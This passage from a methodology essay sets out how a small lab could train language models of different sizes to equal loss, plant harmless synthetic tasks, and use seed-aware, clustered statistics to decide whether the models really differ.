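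The study didn't test circuits or crosscoders, and it matched models on one planted behaviour instead of on loss. Its tools also worked better when they could compare a model with the one it had been trained from. Two separately trained models don't share a starting model, so the tools could do worse on them.

Researchers can test whether a tool works equally well on both models by planting the same harmless behaviour in each, using the same training method, and comparing how often the tool finds it. If the tool finds the behaviour in only one model, its failure to find some other feature in the other model is weak evidence that the feature is absent. Passing this test is also limited evidence, because a tool can find a behaviour planted by one method and miss the same behaviour when the model learned it another way. Ordinary pretraining may differ from all the methods used to plant behaviours.

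## Designing an evaluation that separates tied models

A small laboratory could plant tasks at known frequencies in the training text of language models of different sizes, train the models to the same validation loss, and compare their answers and internals. This experiment is still missing from the literature. The laboratory could afford the training, but deciding in advance which results would count as a difference is harder.

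### Training models that tie

The scaling law predicts that three models will tie at a loss of about 2.95 nats: one with 600 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, one with 300 million trained on 8.9 billion, and one with 100 million trained on 27 billion. All three should use the same tokenizer and the same corpus, without repeated text. Training each model with five seeds requires 15 runs, which together take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or ten days on a single GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

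The prediction could easily be wrong by 0.1 nats, so a pilot should come first. It should train one seed of each size at a constant learning rate, then lower the rate separately for copies of several checkpoints, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this schedule reaches about the same validation loss as the common cosine schedule.

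Suppose the smallest model ends 0.13 nats above the other two. By the scaling law, it would need about twice as much text to catch up. It is cheaper to stop the larger models earlier, at about 4.4 billion tokens for the 600-million model and 6.2 billion for the 300-million one. The other seeds can then use the adjusted lengths. It is worth budgeting for a spare run, since one of three seeds diverged in one configuration of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*

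The laboratory also has to decide how close the losses must be. On a benchmark where scores rise by 4 points for every 0.1 nats, a mismatch of 0.01 nats is worth 0.4 points, which seems tolerable. A non-significant difference in loss is not enough, because very noisy runs would nearly always pass. A better rule is that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in average loss must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. With k seeds per model and a standard deviation of s between seeds, the interval extends

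t · s · √(2/k)

to either side, where t is 1.86 for five seeds. If s is 0.0033 nats, that is 0.004, so the average losses may differ by up to 0.006. If s is 0.011, it is 0.013, and even identical averages would fail. The laboratory would then need at least eight seeds per model or a wider tolerance.

### Planting tasks at known frequencies

Huang and colleagues' method of inserting invented tasks into ordinary training text is easy to copy. Huang and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of some training sequences with a three-token example and an end-of-document marker. Two tasks are enough to start with:

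- A phone book of random names and numbers, like Jelassi and colleagues', tests recall. Every model should be at chance on entries that were not in its training text. If one isn't, the test has a leak.
- The comparison task is Huang and colleagues' own, in which a model has to tell whether the first of two numbers, written as random words, is smaller. The numbers from 0 to 99 give 10,000 ordered pairs, half for training and half for testing. A model can recall the answers to the training pairs, but it needs a rule for the others.

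At equal frequency, each of the 5,000 training pairs would appear this often:

| Examples per million tokens | 600 million parameters | 300 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 times | 178 times | 540 times |
| 10 | 12 times | 18 times | 54 times |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |

The training text should therefore also contain a second version of each task that uses different words and gives every model the same total number of examples (equal exposure).

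All these tasks can be included in one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. Its validation loss stayed very close to that of the original model. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments didn't use, it scored 55.2% and the original scored 55.5%, a gap well within sampling error.

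Planted tasks could still affect each other. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a checkpoint with about 1% of the text replaced by one experiment's data, then measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign that their own experiments interacted. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy did raise accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interactions. They warn that experiments on similar behaviours may interact. Two versions of the comparison task are very similar, so the laboratory should run this check before the main training.

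The most frequent version of each task should also be easy enough for all three models to learn. When Bordt and Pawelczyk planted synthetic maths problems, models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve them, but a 179-million-parameter model did not. A task like that would separate the tied models without showing whether rarity contributed to the difference.

### Writing down the predictions

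Before training, choose 250 of the comparison task's training pairs and give them the wrong answer on purpose. A model that recalls its training text will reproduce these errors, while a model that follows the rule will not. Here is what four strategies predict, as the share of pairs answered correctly:

| Strategy | Ordinary training pairs | New pairs | New pairs where the first number misleads | Training pairs with a planted error |
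|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, otherwise guess | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Call the first number smaller if it is below 50 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Compare the two numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compare, but recall the exceptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In a pair such as 30 and 10, the first number is misleading because it is below 50 but is the larger of the two. About a quarter of all pairs are like this. A model could score 75% on new pairs either by looking only at the first number or by comparing the two numbers correctly half the time and guessing otherwise. Testing on just the misleading pairs separates these approaches, because the first scores 0% and the second still scores 75%.

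The evaluation also needs written predictions for natural skills. For example, the earlier results suggest that the 600-million model will be slightly better on facts and the 100-million model slightly better on code.

### Measuring in order of cost

1. **Loss by group.** Compare the models' losses on the answer tokens of each planted task, and on facts, code and rare words in the validation set. This needs only one pass over the text.
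2. **Agreement on single items.** Compare models of different size with each other, and seeds of the same size with each other.
3. **Challenge sets.** Test the new, misleading and planted-error pairs, along with altered versions of natural questions.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Teach each model the comparison task with a new set of words, using several learning rates. Record how many examples it needs and how much it forgets.
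5. **Interventions.** Change activations inside the models, starting with the tasks on which their behaviour differs.

Huang and colleagues have already shown where to intervene for the comparison task. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a model's activations that causally encode a chosen property. They found that a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of the numbers in models that had learned the task.

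For the pair 20 and 50, the correct answer is "smaller". If we replace the value for 20 along that direction with the value for 70, a model that compares the numbers should change its answer. If we use the value for 40 instead, its answer should stay the same. We wouldn't expect a model that recalls whole pairs to follow this pattern.

Researchers have to find the direction separately in each model, and the search might fail in one of them. The frequent version of the task provides a check, because all three models should have learned its rule. If the intervention works on the frequent version in the 100-million model but fails on the rare one, that failure is stronger evidence that the model hasn't learned the rare version's rule than it would be without the check.

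### How many items

Suppose two models score about 70% and the laboratory wants to detect a difference of δ = 3 points. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²,

where n is the number of items and v is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two scores.

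If each model answers its own random sample of items, v is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If both answer the same items, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those items, then

v = d − δ².

With d = 10%, one model might be the only one right on 6.5% of the items and the other on 3.5%. That makes v about 0.099.

It is hard to predict how small d will be. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed over 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks v is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.21, twice the value above.

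| Design | v | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 0.42 | About 3,700 per model |
| Same items, Wang's rule of thumb | 0.21 | About 1,800 |
| Same items, models disagree on 10% | 0.099 | About 860 |

The figure of 860 is therefore realistic only for models that agree unusually often. The pilot runs can give a better estimate of d. Averaging over several answers from one model, or over seeds, also helps because it removes some of the random variation on each item.

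### Error bars for related questions

These formulas assume that items are independent, but items often aren't. If a model has misplaced the word for 37, it will fail on many pairs that contain this word. Ten questions about one passage, or ten paraphrases of one question, cause the same problem.

Miller's solution is to add up the deviations within each cluster of related items before squaring them. If x_i is the difference between the models' scores on item i, and x̄ is the average difference, then

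standard error = (1/n) · √(Σ_c (Σ_i (x_i − x̄))²),

where the inner sum runs over the items in cluster c. When errors within a cluster go in the same direction, they accumulate instead of cancelling. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this standard error was three times the naive one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

When items come in clusters of m and their differences have a correlation of r within a cluster, the required number of items grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten paraphrases per question and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so the requirement rises from 860 items to about 3,200, or 320 questions. In the comparison task, every pair belongs to two clusters, one for each word. A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, can account for this by resampling words instead of pairs.

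### Error bars for seeds

Adding test items doesn't remove the variation between training runs. A seed can shift a model's answers on many items at once, as Wang points out, so its effect doesn't average out over a long test.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of noise on ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. The figures below are in percentage points, with their 95% intervals for the choice of items converted to standard errors:

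| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

Neither kind of noise can be used to estimate the other. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. Wang compared pairs of seeds with a test that accounts only for variation between items. The test found significant differences more often than expected for equally good seeds on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and less often than expected on HellaSwag. Two runs can therefore differ significantly even when their recipes are equally good.

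If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between seeds, and k is the number of seeds per model, the two sources combine approximately as

standard error² = v/n + (s_A² + s_B²)/k.

With 860 items, v = 0.099, five seeds per model and a standard deviation between seeds of s = 1 point, seed variation raises the standard error from 1.07 to 1.24 points. The chance of detecting a 3-point difference falls from 80% to about 67%, and it takes about 1,300 items to restore it to 80%. These figures are rough because averaging over seeds also lowers v, and five seeds give an uncertain estimate of s.

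*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no formula for v. It draws five seeds at random from each model's five, allowing repeats. It draws items the same way, using the same ones for both models, and computes the difference in average score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Seeds of differently sized models have no natural pairing, so each model's seeds should be drawn separately. With five seeds, this method underestimates the variance due to seeds by about a fifth.

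### Decision rules

A difference counts as an effect of size and training data only if it exceeds what changing the seed alone would produce. The confidence interval that covers both seeds and items must therefore exclude zero. If each model has only one run but an estimate of the seed noise is available, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides a simpler threshold of about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, that threshold is 2.8 points.

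With only three seeds, matching signs are weak evidence of an effect, since three random effects share a sign a quarter of the time. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports average gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points from an extra training stage across three matched pairs of runs, while the effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to 0.9. The first result is convincing because the three gains are nearly equal.

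A difference counts as one of strategy only if behaviour and intervention agree. The table lists the main patterns:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No difference, and the interval lies within ±3 points | The models are about equally good at this task |
| No difference, but a wide interval | Nothing yet |
| Loss differs on a group of tokens, but accuracy doesn't | A difference in confidence, possibly too small to change answers |
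| The larger model recalls more phone numbers, even at equal frequency | An advantage in storing facts that isn't due to exposure |
| The smaller model is ahead at equal frequency but not at equal exposure | An effect of seeing more examples |
| Only forgetting after fine-tuning differs | A difference in robustness, not in strategy |
| New and planted-error pairs separate the models, but interventions are unclear | A difference in behaviour whose cause is unknown |
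| The same pairs separate the models, and interventions follow the predicted pattern | Different strategies |
| Interventions differ, but behaviour doesn't | Different internal methods or a faulty tool, so look for new items on which the methods would disagree |

The design changes model size and the amount of training text together, so it can't isolate the effect of size. The versions with equal exposure use the same number of examples of the planted task, but other differences in training remain.

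### With only API access

Someone who can only send prompts to two deployed models can't retrain them, plant tasks or change their activations. They can match the models' losses only if the provider returns the probability of every token in a supplied text. They can still measure how often the models agree on single items, and test them with challenge sets, altered questions and paraphrases. They can also fine-tune the models if the provider offers it.

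*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a procedure that suits this case. Both models answer the same questions, and the analysis resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases. The researcher fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Two controls show whether the procedure works:

- In the null test, the researcher compares two sets of answers from the same model. The analysis should find no difference, apart from the expected rate of false alarms.
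- In a positive control, the models are known to differ. One could, for instance, instruct one copy of a model to use the suspected shortcut. The analysis should detect it.

Deployed models often give different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to ask each question several times. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that, for a model that solves half of them, a difference between two models must reach 11 points to be significant if one treats their scores as independent and uses one answer per problem. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers more repeatable. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation within questions into variation between them, which repeated answers can't average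 out.

The conclusions must also be narrower. Altered questions may show that one model relies on recall, but without training runs with other seeds or details of the training, evaluators can't tell whether the cause is the model's size, its data or chance.

### Objections

The evaluation needs ten GPU-days, which is within reach of most university groups, even if pilots and fine-tuning double it. Dropping the 300-million-parameter model would cut the compute by 30%. Using fewer seeds is riskier. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses four seeds only for its smallest models. That was enough because the perplexity gaps of 0.40 to 1.05 were far larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 0.08. Differences between tied models will probably be closer in size to the variation between seeds.

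*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of a training run, with three different sets of text. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although ARC-Easy ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. This method probably understates the noise, because the three models shared the first 90% of their training, but it is still much better than having no estimate.

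**Artificial tasks may not represent natural ones.** This is the most serious of the three objections. A three-word example always has the same form, while people express a natural skill in many ways. However, the researcher knows an artificial task's frequency and controls its content, and natural benchmarks are noisy at this scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

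The laboratory can reduce the problem by planting some facts in varied wording, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with texts about invented people and things. It can also take tasks with similar functions from the ordinary training text for comparison, as Huang and colleagues did with two tasks. The best test is whether the 600-million model, if it learns planted rules at lower frequencies, also does better on natural procedures that are equally rare in the corpus. If it doesn't, the conclusion applies only to the planted tasks.

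Researchers who run enough tests will find a difference between two models even if none exists. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 64% of the time. Writing down a few main predictions before testing is the most helpful safeguard. Any other finding is exploratory and needs confirmation on items set aside at the start.

For the main tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/m, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as discoveries. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are discoveries. Without the correction, the fourth would also count because its p-value is below 0.05. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python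 library for such comparisons that supports paired and clustered results.

The correction doesn't filter out differences that are real but trivial, which any two models will show on a long enough test, so the laboratory should choose a minimum difference that matters, such as the 3 points used here. It should also run the entire analysis on two groups of seeds of the same model. If that comparison produces as many "differences" as the one between sizes, the results are not evidence of an effect of size or data.
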